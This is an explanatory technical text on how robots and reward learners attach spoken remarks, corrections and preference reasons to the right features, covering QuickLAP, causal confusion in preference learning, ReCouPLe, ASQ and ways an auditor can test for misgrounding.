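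Such delays are realistic. In their user studies of QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues needed about a second to capture the audio, one to two seconds to transcribe it, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of two language-model calls, a total of roughly 3 to 6 seconds. That was fast enough for those studies, but in their driving simulation the four interventions begin only about 1.4 seconds apart. If the simulated driver had spoken aloud, a remark about the first intervention would not have been ready until the third began, and might not have been ready until after the run had ended. The simulation supplies each remark as text together with its correction, so it doesn't test this problem.

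People may also speak late because they notice a mistake only when its consequences appear. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI agents repairing a robot's program after a failure sometimes chose to repair a step well before the point where the robot stopped. The study did not involve spoken remarks, but a user who complains about spilled coffee may likewise be reacting to a tilt that happened several seconds earlier. To check for timing errors, the auditor can move the stretch of trajectory given to the learner back by one second at a time. If the right feature then appears, the learner had been given the wrong part of the movement.

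Finally, a remark may not specify whether it applies only to this occasion or expresses a standing preference. "Keep away from the table" could express a permanent wish, or the table could just have wet paint on it today. A learner that stores only weights cannot record the exception, so it gives more weight to avoiding the table on every later trip. Sumers and colleagues showed in their mushroom simulations how a listener can infer whether a speaker is thinking about one choice or many. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) followed this work with an online experiment in which such models inferred rewards well.

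The best test for this error comes from work on chatbots. *RLVF* (2024) used 100 pieces of verbal feedback, each meant to apply only in some contexts, and found that existing methods also applied them where they were irrelevant. A training method that penalised this reduced the problem substantially, but the models followed the feedback slightly less where it did apply. An auditor can test a reward learner in a similar way, by trying each remark in one scene where it should apply and one where it shouldn't. For example, if "Keep away from the table" was said because the paint was wet, and it still changes the route after the paint has dried, the learner has treated a temporary condition as a preference about tables.

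### Combining the remark with a correction

QuickLAP uses the driver's physical correction to infer what an utterance refers to. Its first language-model call returns the relevance mask r, and its second returns a proposed shift μ in each weight and a confidence m in each shift.

For each feature i, the learner then looks for the change d in its weight that makes the following expression as large as possible:

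d·ΔΦ_i − Λ_i d²/2 − (μ_i − d)²/(2σ_i²)

The first term rewards a change in the direction of the driver's correction. The second penalises any departure from the old weight. The third penalises any difference from the shift that the language model proposed. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for d gives the QuickLAP update:

new θ_i = θ_i + (σ_i² ΔΦ_i + μ_i) / (Λ_i σ_i² + 1)

The symbols have these meanings:

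- θ_i is the current weight of feature i, which earlier formulas called w_i.
- ΔΦ_i is the change that the correction made to the feature, that is, its total over the corrected trajectory minus its total over the planned one.
- μ_i is the shift in the weight that the language model reads out of the remark.
- σ_i² is the variance of that shift. It equals k²(1 − m_i)²/(0.001 + m_i)², so it shrinks as the confidence m_i rises. The constant k sets the scale.
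- Λ_i is the precision of the old weight, or how firmly the learner holds on to it. With the published settings it is about 1 if the mask marks the feature and 1,000,000 if it doesn't.

If a marked feature has Λ = 1 and k = 1, and we ignore the 0.001, the update multiplies the shift by 1/(σ² + 1) and the correction by σ²/(σ² + 1). These two shares add up to 1.

At a confidence of m = 0.9, σ² = 0.1²/0.9² = 0.012, so the shift is multiplied by about 0.99 and the correction by about 0.01. At m = 0.3, σ² = 0.7²/0.3² = 5.44, so the shift is multiplied by about 0.16 and the correction by about 0.84. If the driver's nudge raised the cone feature by 0.4 and the language model's output were a shift of 2, the weight on cones would rise by 1.98 at m = 0.9 and by 0.65 at m = 0.3.

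Low confidence makes the update smaller but doesn't resolve which object the driver meant. Suppose the mask marks both the cone and the puddle after "Stay away!", and the nudge raised the cone feature by 0.4 and the puddle feature by 0.3. The language model proposes a shift of 1 for each, with a confidence of 0.3. The weight on cones then rises by 0.49 and the weight on puddles by 0.41. The learner is relying mainly on the nudge, which can't separate the two objects either.

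### When full confidence overrides the mask

For an unmarked feature, the large Λ_i normally keeps the weight almost still. But Λ_i appears in the formula only as a product with σ_i². At m = 1 the variance σ_i² is zero, the product vanishes, and the update reduces to θ_i + μ_i for every feature, marked or not. With k = 1 and the published value of Λ, the share of the proposed shift that gets through is:

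| Confidence m | Marked feature | Unmarked feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the driver mentions only the cone, but the second call returns a shift of 2 for the puddle with a confidence of 1, the weight on puddles rises by 2. This can happen because the published prompt requires a shift and a confidence for every feature, even those the mask excludes. Full confidence is harmless when the shift is zero, as it should be for an unrelated feature. An auditor should search the logs for unmarked features with a nonzero shift and a confidence above about 0.99.

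QuickLAP caps each shift at five times the size of ΔΦ_i, which protects features that did not change during the correction but not those that changed along with the intended feature. If the nudge left the car's distance from the puddle unchanged, the cap reduces the puddle's shift to zero even at full confidence. If the nudge changed the puddle feature by 0.2, the cap still allows a shift of up to 1.

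The cap also means that a remark changes nothing if the driver speaks without touching the wheel, because every ΔΦ_i is then zero and the cap reduces every shift to zero. Abi Nader and colleagues leave interventions by voice alone to future work.

### Results for vague and specific wording

In the driving simulations, Abi Nader and colleagues tested six wordings on four roads, with up to four interventions per run. They compared QuickLAP with a learner that used only the corrections, and with a version that used the mask to select features but took the size of each change from the correction. These are the normalized weight errors:

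| Remark | Mask and correction | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|
| "Be careful." | 0.387 | 0.277 |
| "Watch out for that thing." | 0.369 | 0.206 |
| "Stay away from that thing." | 0.369 | 0.207 |
| "Stay away from construction zones." | 0.369 | 0.209 |
| "Avoid the obstacle." | 0.369 | 0.188 |
| "Steer clear of the cone." | 0.369 | 0.167 |

Corrections alone gave an error of 0.514. Adding even "Be careful" cut that by almost half, and naming the cone cut it by about two thirds.

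In the middle column, the error of the mask-and-correction version is identical to four decimal places for five of the six wordings, so the language model probably returned the same masks for all five. If so, "that thing" and "the cone" led to the same choice of features, and QuickLAP did better with "the cone" because the second call returned a larger or more confident shift.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated driver always meant the cone. A learner that attached every remark to the cone would have passed with all six wordings. The simulation would have tested reference better if "that thing" had sometimes meant the puddle. The corrections were also more informative than a person's rougher nudges would be, because Abi Nader and colleagues generated them by running the car's planner with the driver's true weights.

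QuickLAP did worst on a three-lane road with a cone, a puddle and another car. Its error there was 0.347, compared with 0.450 for corrections alone. That is still far from this driver's preferences, since a full substitution among six features gives an error of 0.33. The error may not come from misgrounding, because the largest true weight was on other cars and none of the remarks was about them.

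In a second simulation, a robot arm carried a block past an obstacle, and the remarks included "Get away", "Go left" and "AHH!". Adding the mask to corrections barely reduced the average error, from 0.102 to 0.100, while QuickLAP reduced it to 0.044. "AHH!" doesn't indicate which object it refers to, so whatever the language model inferred from it must have come from the feature changes in its prompt.

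Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version without physical context, in which the language model received only the words, without the feature changes or the current weights. The error rose markedly in both simulations, and the model could not identify which feature vague commands such as "Stay away!" referred to.

This version differs from "Language Only", in which the language model still receives the feature changes, but the update ignores the correction and relies on the proposed shift. In simulation, Language Only did about as well as full QuickLAP. Its error was 0.043 on the robot arm and 0.202 on the busiest road, where QuickLAP's was 0.206. The correction seems to have helped mainly by giving the language model context for interpreting the words.

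### Drivers using their own words

The results changed when people chose their own words. In a pilot with 12 expert users, both versions again did better than corrections alone. Abi Nader and colleagues then tested 15 non-experts in the driving simulator. Participants watched the behaviour they had to teach, corrected the car with a steering wheel and spoken remarks, and then watched what it had learned. Each participant did this three times, once with corrections alone, once with Language Only and once with QuickLAP.

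QuickLAP had significantly lower error than Language Only (p = 0.015) and than corrections alone (p = 0.040). Participants ranked it above both and found it more understandable and collaborative than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the weakness of Language Only to indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which match no single feature. When the language model assigns low confidence to its interpretation of such a phrase, QuickLAP gives more weight to the steering. Context also helped with speech errors. When one participant's "cone" came out as "coin", the system still found the right object because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

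The study supports combining speech with steering, but a lower error doesn't by itself show that the combination prevented misgrounding. Each participant also used the three methods on three different roads. The researchers varied which method was paired with which road, but with 15 people, some differences between the roads may still affect the comparison.

QuickLAP also assumes that the language model is calibrated, meaning that its proposed shift is correct on average and its confidence is a sound guide to how far off the shift might be. Abi Nader and colleagues consider this reasonable given their results, but they did not test it by, for example, altering the confidence values and measuring the effect. At a confidence of 0.9, the driver's steering correction has only 1% of the weight, so it does almost nothing to prevent the error if the language model is confidently wrong.

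The shifts are also doubtful because the system prompt limits them to a range of 0 to 6, while the next message specifies a change "with direction". A language model that keeps to the range cannot output a negative shift, so its shifts will be too high on average for any feature whose weight should fall.

An auditor who has labels for the intended features can test the confidence values by grouping the proposed shifts by confidence and calculating, for each group, how often the speaker meant the proposed feature. If features with a confidence of 0.9 are right no more often than those with 0.5, the update is using confidence values that carry no information about what the speaker meant.

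### Asking the user

If neither the words nor the movement identifies the feature, the learner can ask. Questions take up the user's time, so the learner needs a rule for when to ask one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory. It compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result of acting after the answer:

value of a question = expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now

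The learner asks the question with the largest value, provided that this exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose the coffee-carrying robot hears "Stay away" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the speaker meaning the laptop, 0.3 to the table and 0.1 to the person. Acting on the right object has a utility of 1 and acting on a wrong one has a utility of 0, so if the robot acts now, it should choose the laptop, for an expected utility of 0.6. Asking "The laptop, the table or the person?" raises expected utility to 1, a gain of 0.4, if the answer is always correct. Asking "Do you mean the laptop?" gains 0.3, because after a "no" the robot still has to guess between the table and the person. Asking "Do you mean the person?" gains only 0.1. If asking a question reduces utility by 0.2, either of the first two questions is worth asking, but the third isn't.

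Dong and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with simulated users. In one, adapted from the flight game of Lin and colleagues, the agent sees five of a customer's earlier choices, may ask questions, and then predicts the next choice. Across all tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

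In guessing games about animals and diseases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule beat the best alternative at a cost of 0.05 per question (5.01 against 3.65) but lost to it at 0.10 (1.38 against 2.28). At 0.20, an agent using the rule still asked questions that weren't worth their cost and scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. A likely reason is that the rule depends on the language model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be fairly reliable for animals but less so for diseases.

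*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked. Its system, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user wants and simulates the user's likely answers and corrections. It asks a question only if asking looks better than acting.

One of their tests used cooking tasks in a simulated household with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model that the benchmark's creators had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, so the examples account for about half of its lead. It still did about as well without them as a system that always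 asked, and it asked one eleventh as many questions.

In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when the simulated user could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total. None of the other methods adjusted this way. Raising a model's general reasoning effort did not help either, and GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification above the low setting.

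A reward learner has less reason to rely on later corrections. The user may correct it with another "Stay away!", which again does not specify the object to avoid. Or the robot may happen to avoid both the laptop and the person, so the user makes no correction and the weight stays on the wrong object until a trip on which the two are apart. Both studies judge a question by its effect on the current task, but a reward weight also affects later tasks. If a question is worth 0.05 on one trip and the wrong weight would otherwise last for 20 similar trips, the question is worth about 1 in total.

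All the users in these two studies were simulated, and people may find some questions hard to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) therefore describes a robot that chooses questions partly by how easy they are to answer. If there are two laptops on the table, the robot might ask about colour or shape and keep asking questions until only one candidate is left.

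Some evidence from real users also suggests that naming the uncertain feature helps. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations and then explains in words which feature it is unsure about, so that the person can address it in the next demonstration. In a study with a physical robot, these explanations led to rewards closer to what people wanted than the other forms of query did.

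Naming a feature could also prompt people to express a preference they didn't have. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a study in which some questions about the coffee task included an explanation that named the uncertain feature. The researchers had told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The explanation could remind participants of one of these goals, but the study could not show whether it would create a new preference. A robot that asks "The laptop, the table or the person?" should therefore also offer "none of these", so that a user who was thinking of something else doesn't have to pick an object they didn't mean.

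## Features that change together in the situation being discussed

A learner can attach a person's judgement to the wrong feature even when the judgement is clear and the learner has seen the behaviour it refers to. Suppose a car like the one in QuickLAP can avoid a cone only by leaving its lane. The driver, who cares about cones but not lanes, watches the car swerve and says "good". The remark fits the distance from the cone and the distance from the lane's centre equally well. These features are correlated, meaning that their values rise and fall together in this context, so the learner can't tell from the context which one the driver meant.

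### Praise that fits both features

Feature 1 is the distance from the cone and feature 2 is the distance from the lane's centre, scaled so that each swerve raises both by the same amount. The driver's true weights are w = (10, 0). In the regression model of Sumers and colleagues, the learner takes the feature vector f = (0.5, 0.5) from the trajectory, and the driver's praise has a sentiment of ζ = f·w = 5.

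With the same starting values as before (weights of 0, variances of 25 and σ² = 0.5), Σf = (12.5, 12.5) and f·Σf + σ² = 13, so each weight moves to 12.5 × 5 / 13 = 4.81. The learner has assigned half the credit to a feature that the driver doesn't care about.

Repeating the praise doesn't help distinguish the two weights. After ten identical remarks, the weights are (4.98, 4.98). Weights of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all predict a sentiment of 5 for this swerve, so the praise gives information only about the sum of the two weights. The variance of the sum falls from 50 to 1.92 after one remark and to 0.20 after ten, but the variance of the difference stays at 50 however often the driver repeats the praise.

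A small difference between the features' values is enough for praise to start separating them. Suppose one swerve gives f = (0.6, 0.4) with a sentiment of 6 and another gives f = (0.4, 0.6) with a sentiment of 4. Those two remarks move the weights to (8.24, 1.57). But this depends on the learner distinguishing a 6 from a 4, and a sentiment tool that gives every "good" the same score would remove that difference.

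### One remark about a single feature

After the first "good", each weight has a variance of 12.98, and the covariance between the two is −12.02, a correlation of −0.93. The learner is fairly sure that the weights add up to about 10, so if one is higher than 4.81, the other should be lower by nearly the same amount.

The driver now says that keeping away from the cone is good, with a sentiment of 10. If the learner grounds this correctly, f = (1, 0). The predicted sentiment was 4.81, so the gap is 5.19. Σf is (12.98, −12.02) and the denominator is 13.48, so the cone weight rises by 5.00 and the lane weight falls by 4.63. The result is (9.81, 0.18), very close to the true weights. The lane weight fell even though the driver never mentioned the lane, because the covariance between the two weights is negative.

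If the learner grounds the same remark to the lane, f = (0, 1) and the weights become (0.18, 9.81). The praise did not determine at all how to divide the weight between the two features, so whichever one the learner picks ends up with nearly all of it. The normalized weight error is 0.29 at the starting weights of (4.81, 4.81). Grounding the remark correctly lowers the error to 0.0002, while grounding it to the lane raises it to 0.98.

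The earlier, accurate praise makes the misgrounding worse. Without that praise, a misgrounded remark would leave the cone weight at 0 with a variance of 25, and the large variance would still show that the learner had learned nothing about cones. When the praise comes first, the weight ends at 0.18 with a variance of only 2.26. This amounts to high confidence that cones don't matter, although the true weight of 10 is about 6.5 standard deviations away.

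A second remark about the cone, grounded correctly this time, brings the weights to (8.22, 8.22). Those weights predict a sentiment of 8.22 for the swerve that the driver had rated at 5, an error of more than four times the standard deviation of the noise. The update doesn't revisit old remarks, so it won't detect this error. An auditor who has kept the old remarks can recompute the predicted sentiment for each one, and a run of large errors is a reason to check the grounding of later remarks about the same features.

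### Accurate comparisons and bad behaviour

The same problem exists without language. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied learners that see pairs of trajectories and are told only which one is better. Such learners usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

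Only the difference in reward matters, so any feature that is reliably higher in the preferred trajectory can account for the choice.

Tien and colleagues used simulated tasks with a known true reward. In the three main ones, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward, replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to get 324 trajectories of varying quality, and compared every pair, which gave 52,326 labelled comparisons. A neural network learned a reward from these. They then trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with these results over three runs:

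| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so poor training of the policies doesn't explain the failures. In feeding, for example, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

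In the feeding task, the network had learned to base reward on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Most training trajectories approached the face from the front, where the two quantities change together. They stop changing together behind the head, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in high-reward states. The arm learned to fold up and spin, which gave the speed feature values far larger than any in the network's training data.

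Removing the irrelevant features from the network's input greatly improved reaching. It didn't improve feeding, because the signed difference is computed from the positions that the true reward depends on, so an auditor who removes only the obviously irrelevant features would leave it in.

Hiding a relevant feature also reduced success. The robot fed successfully 97% of the time when the network could observe where the food was, but only 4% when it could not. Without that feature, the learned reward put extra weight on the remaining ones, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information affected how well the reward was learned, not how well the robot could control its arm.

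Accuracy on unseen comparisons was a poor guide to how the trained policies behaved. These comparisons come from the same kinds of trajectories as the training ones and contain the same correlations. Some networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In one feeding test, Tien and colleagues compared a reward learned from slightly noisy preferences with one learned from perfect preferences. The reward from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward on the training states, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

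The failure doesn't always occur. On a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the larger datasets roughly agreed with the true one. The preferences were simulated, and people's choices would contain other kinds of error.

### Reasons that pick out moments

If a comparison can't show which feature mattered, the person can be asked to explain their choice. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) describes an early system that does this. A person watches two clips of a robot crossing a room with people in it, picks the better one, and may type a reason. GPT-4 receives the reason and a list of features (distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed). For each feature it labels as relevant, it returns whether the person was pleased or displeased and whether the feature's value was high or low.

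The system then searches the preferred clip for the short stretch in which that feature was highest or lowest. Training raises the reward for that stretch if the person was pleased and lowers it if they were displeased. Training also uses the ordinary comparison.

In simulation, this method learned faster from 200 comparisons than a learner without reasons did from 400. But the simulated teacher supplied the relevant features directly, so these runs didn't test whether a language model would misread the reasons. Holk and colleagues then recruited two groups of 20 people online, with 400 comparisons per group. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, while the one trained without them reached about 0.6.

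Reading the reason correctly does not fully solve the problem of correlated features, because the reason only selects a stretch of movement, and the reward network is trained on everything that happened in it. Suppose someone writes "it stayed away from people", and the robot was farthest from people while driving slowly along a wall. The whole stretch gets the extra reward, so the network can learn to reward being near the wall or driving slowly. Knowing when the good behavior happened helps only if other features were not changing along with it.

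### Reasons that pick out a direction

ReCouPLe uses the reason to divide up the reward itself. It comes from Hwang and colleagues, the group behind the example of the red and blue boxes, who are not the group behind Masked IRL. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ(τ), and a fixed language model turns the task description into a list of the same length, θ. The reward is φ(τ)·θ. The same language model turns the stated reason into a third list, ψ, which the method treats as a direction. It splits the trajectory's numbers into a part along that direction and a remainder:

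φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits the same way, into a part the reason explains, r∥ = φ∥·θ, and a part it doesn't, r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Training requires r∥ alone to predict the person's choice. The stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, also penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, requires only that the difference in r∥ be larger than the difference in r⊥. Another term prevents r∥ from making up the whole reward.

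In a made-up example, each trajectory has two numbers, the first for size and the second for colour, and θ = (1, 1). A clip of the robot picking up a large red cube has φ = (2, 3) and one with a small blue cube has φ = (1, 0), so their rewards are 5 and 1. The person chose the large red cube, so the ranking is right, but 3 of the 4 points between the clips come from colour. If the colours are swapped, the small red cube scores 4 and the large blue one scores 2. If the person's reason is "the cube is larger" and ψ = (1, 0), ReCouPLe-EC penalises the reward gap due to colour until only size separates the original two clips.

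Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with two cubes on a table, where the robot should always handle the larger one. The larger cube was always red when the task was to pick up or pull, and always blue when it was to place or push. After training, they swapped the colours. They compared ReCouPLe with a learner that ignored reasons, and with a simpler use of reasons adapted from Peng and colleagues. The simpler method adds a training goal that the preferred clip should score higher along ψ, but leaves the rest of the reward alone. The percentages below show how often each learner ranked the clips correctly after the swap, averaged over the tasks:

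| Learner | Two tasks, state data | Four tasks, state data | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 71% | 86% | 42% | 71% |
| Simpler use of reasons | 71% | 85% | 55% | 89% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 72% | 82% | 68% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 88% | 88% | 85% | 99% |

Before the swap, nearly every learner in the table was right at least 85% of the time on every task. Accuracy fell most on the picking task from images. Without reasons, a learner trained on two tasks was right only 17% of the time after the swap, so it was following colour in about five cases out of six. It did so even though the task description contained the words "larger cube".

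With four tasks and state data, the learner without reasons did almost as well as ReCouPLe-EC and better than ReCouPLe-IC. The larger cube is red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two. This already weakens the link between colour and size, so the reasons add less.

Naming the right feature seems to have helped little by itself. When Hwang and colleagues removed the constraint on r⊥, average accuracy with two tasks and state data fell from 87% to 73%, about the accuracy of the learner without reasons. In the regression model, the negative covariance automatically reduces the credit given to the other feature. A neural network trained on comparisons has no such mechanism, so ReCouPLe has to add one.

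The method also worked with incomplete and varied language. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe-EC was right 78% of the time on the swapped picking task, compared with 82% when every comparison had a reason. Using sixteen different wordings, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy to 87%. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised accuracy to 91%.

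In the main cube experiments, every comparison carried the same reason. A fixed direction with no meaning might have provided part of the benefit, since it too would have made the tasks share one axis. Hwang and colleagues report no test with meaningless reasons. A second experiment is more convincing on this point because its reasons varied. A robot pushed a puck, and the colour of the background matched the preference during training. When the backgrounds were swapped, a learner without reasons ranked the clips correctly 23% of the time, while ReCouPLe-IC did so 79% of the time. A program with access to the true reward generated all the reasons in both experiments.

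### When the learner misreads the reason

Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's readings with those of one human labeller. GPT-4 identified the right feature 85.7% of the time, the right sentiment 77.1% and the right value, high or low, 80%. In 11.5% of cases it returned a feature that the person had not mentioned. All three accuracy figures are multiples of 1/35, so the sample may have been as small as 35 judgements. If so, the confidence interval for the 85.7% figure is about 71% to 94%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may do better.

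When GPT-4 overlooks a feature, the system keeps the comparison but loses the reason for it. When GPT-4 invents a feature, training rewards or punishes a stretch of movement for something the person never mentioned. Holk and colleagues consider this the more serious error. They found that most misreadings still agreed with the prompt's general description of the robot's goal, which makes them harder to spot because they look like sensible preferences. GPT-4 misread speed most often, perhaps because moving fast helps the robot reach its goal but is less safe around people.

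A misread reason should do more damage in ReCouPLe than in PREDILECT, where a wrong reading adds credit in the wrong place but doesn't force the learner to remove credit from the right one. If, in the example of the two cubes, the person meant size but the learner treats the reason as being about colour, then ψ = (0, 1). Colour predicts the choice perfectly, so the first part of training succeeds. The remaining difference between the clips is due to size, and ReCouPLe-EC penalises it until it disappears. The learner ends up ignoring the feature that the person named, as the regression learner did at (0.18, 9.81). ReCouPLe-IC would let some of the size difference survive.

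Hwang and colleagues assume that reasons are reliable. They say reasons may be noisy in practice, but they did not test wrong ones. An auditor could test this by replacing a known share of the reasons, such as one in nine, with reasons about a correlated feature, and then measuring accuracy after the colour swap. Whether the training error reveals a wrong reason depends on the tasks. If the larger cube is red in every task, a reason misread as "red" fits all the data. If the larger cube is blue in some tasks, the misread reason contradicts the person's choices there, and the training error stays high enough for the auditor to notice.

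### Features that the demonstrations neglect

*Robots That Know What to Ask* approaches the problem from the side of the demonstrations. Its method, ASQ, looks for features that a person may care about but did not show consistently. The underlying model gives the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + β_kθ_kφ_k(τ)),

where θᵢ is the weight of feature i and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θᵢ is. A path that passes the laptop at varying distances could come from someone who doesn't mind about the laptop or from someone who was busy keeping the mug upright.

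ASQ calculates how much each feature varies across about ten demonstrations. Because some features normally vary more than others, it compares each result with the variation from simulated demonstrators who attend to that feature and from others who ignore it. It then picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected and requests new demonstrations of those. When it learns the weights, it uses the new demonstrations for the features it asked about and the old ones for the rest.

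In simulation, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about features at random. Height above the table was a partial exception. Demonstrations that ignored it scored well from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also happened to stay low.

ASQ assumes that features vary independently, given which ones the person attended to, but acknowledges that they are often correlated in practice. For example, a driver who always avoids cones by leaving the lane produces consistent values for both the cone and lane features. Both would look well demonstrated, so nothing would prompt the method to ask about either. It looks for features with too little evidence, not for features that share the same evidence.

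In the physical-robot study, the advantage of naming the feature also depended on recording which feature each demonstration was about. With 12 participants, naming the feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021, while showing the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016 and giving no guidance lowered it by 0.018. When the researchers used the same demonstrations without recording the feature, the gain became a loss of 0.017. The robot always named the right feature, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

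Even when the robot named the correct feature, participants could misunderstand what to do with it. An appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that when the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the person, the spread of that distance across participants rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. Everyone was demonstrating the right feature, but some participants went as far away as they could, while others came closer than before to show a safe working distance.

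### Testing in scenes that separate the features

An auditor can first look for features that the context could not have separated. For each remark that the learner grounded through behaviour, such as "good job", the auditor records the trajectory's feature values, then calculates the correlation between every pair of features across these trajectories. The auditor should use raw values, because if the learner has scaled the feature vector f so that its entries sum to 1 and there are only two features, their correlation will be −1 if they vary and undefined if they are always (0.5, 0.5).

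For two features with correlation r, the variance of each estimated weight is about 1/(1 − r²) times its value if they were unrelated. That is roughly 5 times at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. Checking features in pairs will miss one that tracks a combination of several others, but the learner's covariance matrix can reveal it. After the driver's first "good", the variance is 0.96 in the direction that raises both weights together and still 25, its starting value, in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The context provides no information about any direction that keeps its starting variance. The auditor should calculate these variances without the remarks that name a feature, because a single misgrounded remark would shrink the variance and hide the problem.

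The next step is to build scenes in which the suspect features come apart. For the car, this could be a lane wide enough to pass the cone without leaving it. One route stays in the lane and clear of the cone, with feature values (1, 0). The other leaves the lane on the cone's side, with values (0, 1). The three sets of weights from the worked example score the routes as follows:

| Learned weights | Original scene: swerve or drive straight on | Separated scene: clear of the cone or out of the lane |
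|---|---|---|
| (4.81, 4.81) | 9.62 or 0 | 4.81 or 4.81 |
| (9.81, 0.18) | 9.99 or 0 | 9.81 or 0.18 |
| (0.18, 9.81) | 9.99 or 0 | 0.18 or 9.81 |

All three learners make the right choice in the original scene, however many times the auditor repeats it. Only the separated scene shows which learner has attached the remark to the lane. That learner is also easiest to correct there, because saying "good" about the first route gives f = (1, 0), the same target vector as a correctly grounded remark about the cone.

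The number of separated scenes limits what the auditor can conclude. A learner that chooses correctly in all 20 scenes could still have a true success rate as low as 84%, by the Wilson interval used earlier. The scenes should also include some in which only the cone distance changes and some in which only the lane position changes, since a learner with equal weights will respond to both.

Scenes designed by hand may still leave out states that the learner would reach. For example, someone comparing feeding trajectories is unlikely to include one with the spoon behind the patient's head. The auditor should therefore also train or plan with the learned reward and check which features end up outside the range of the original demonstrations. Tien and colleagues did this by plotting how the learned reward responded to each feature at every moment of the resulting behaviour. In the feeding task,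 the reward for moving the spoon forwards should have become a penalty once the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed positive.

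## Users' words and the learner's feature names

A remark can be clear, in a scene that keeps the features apart, and still change the wrong weight because the user's word isn't on the learner's list. An engineer usually writes that list, often as labels such as "cone_distance", and the user may never see it. The user's words and the list can fail to match in three ways:

- Different word: the learner has the feature, but the user calls it something else, such as "violet" for an object the learner knows as pink.
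- Different level: the user says "move to the right lane" or "be gentler", which involves several features at once or corresponds to none of them exactly.
- Missing feature: the user means something the learner doesn't measure, so the remark lands on the nearest feature that it does.

All three can look the same in a log, with feedback attached to a feature the speaker didn't mean. To tell them apart, the auditor can ask speakers to explain what they meant in their own words, then show them the full feature list with a sentence explaining each entry. A speaker who picks a single entry was using a different word for that feature. To confirm this, the auditor can replace the speaker's word with the feature's name and run the remark again, which should remove the error. A speaker who picks several entries, or says that it depends on the situation, was talking at a different level from the list.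 If a speaker finds no entry that fits, the feature is missing.

A missing feature also shows up in people's choices. A linear reward gives the same score to any two trajectories with the same feature values, whatever the weights are. Suppose the coffee-carrying robot measures only its distance from the laptop and its height above the table. If two routes match on both, the robot scores them equally, even if the mug tilts on one. A user who consistently prefers the level route is using a feature that the robot lacks.

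### Different words for the same thing

In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues at Bell Labs (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. Most computer systems at the time expected users to type exactly the right word, but in every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

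Dumais (2012), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Improving Information Access*, summarises figures from an earlier study by the same group, of which she was a member. They show how often a system would recognise a user's word:

| Words the system accepts for each object | Share of users' words recognised |
|---|---|
| One person's word | 7% to 18% |
| The most popular word | 16% to 36% |
| Three aliases | 38% to 67% |

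A designer who used only their own word would therefore miss at least four users in five. Choosing that word carefully roughly doubled the success rate, but adding synonyms helped more. Furnas and colleagues report, in a passage of their 1987 article quoted by Durusau, that large sets of aliases, or indexes weighted by how often people use each word, improved success by a factor of three to five. Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer (1990) varied the number of names per object in two experiments and found that having many more names markedly improved people's success in searching for items.

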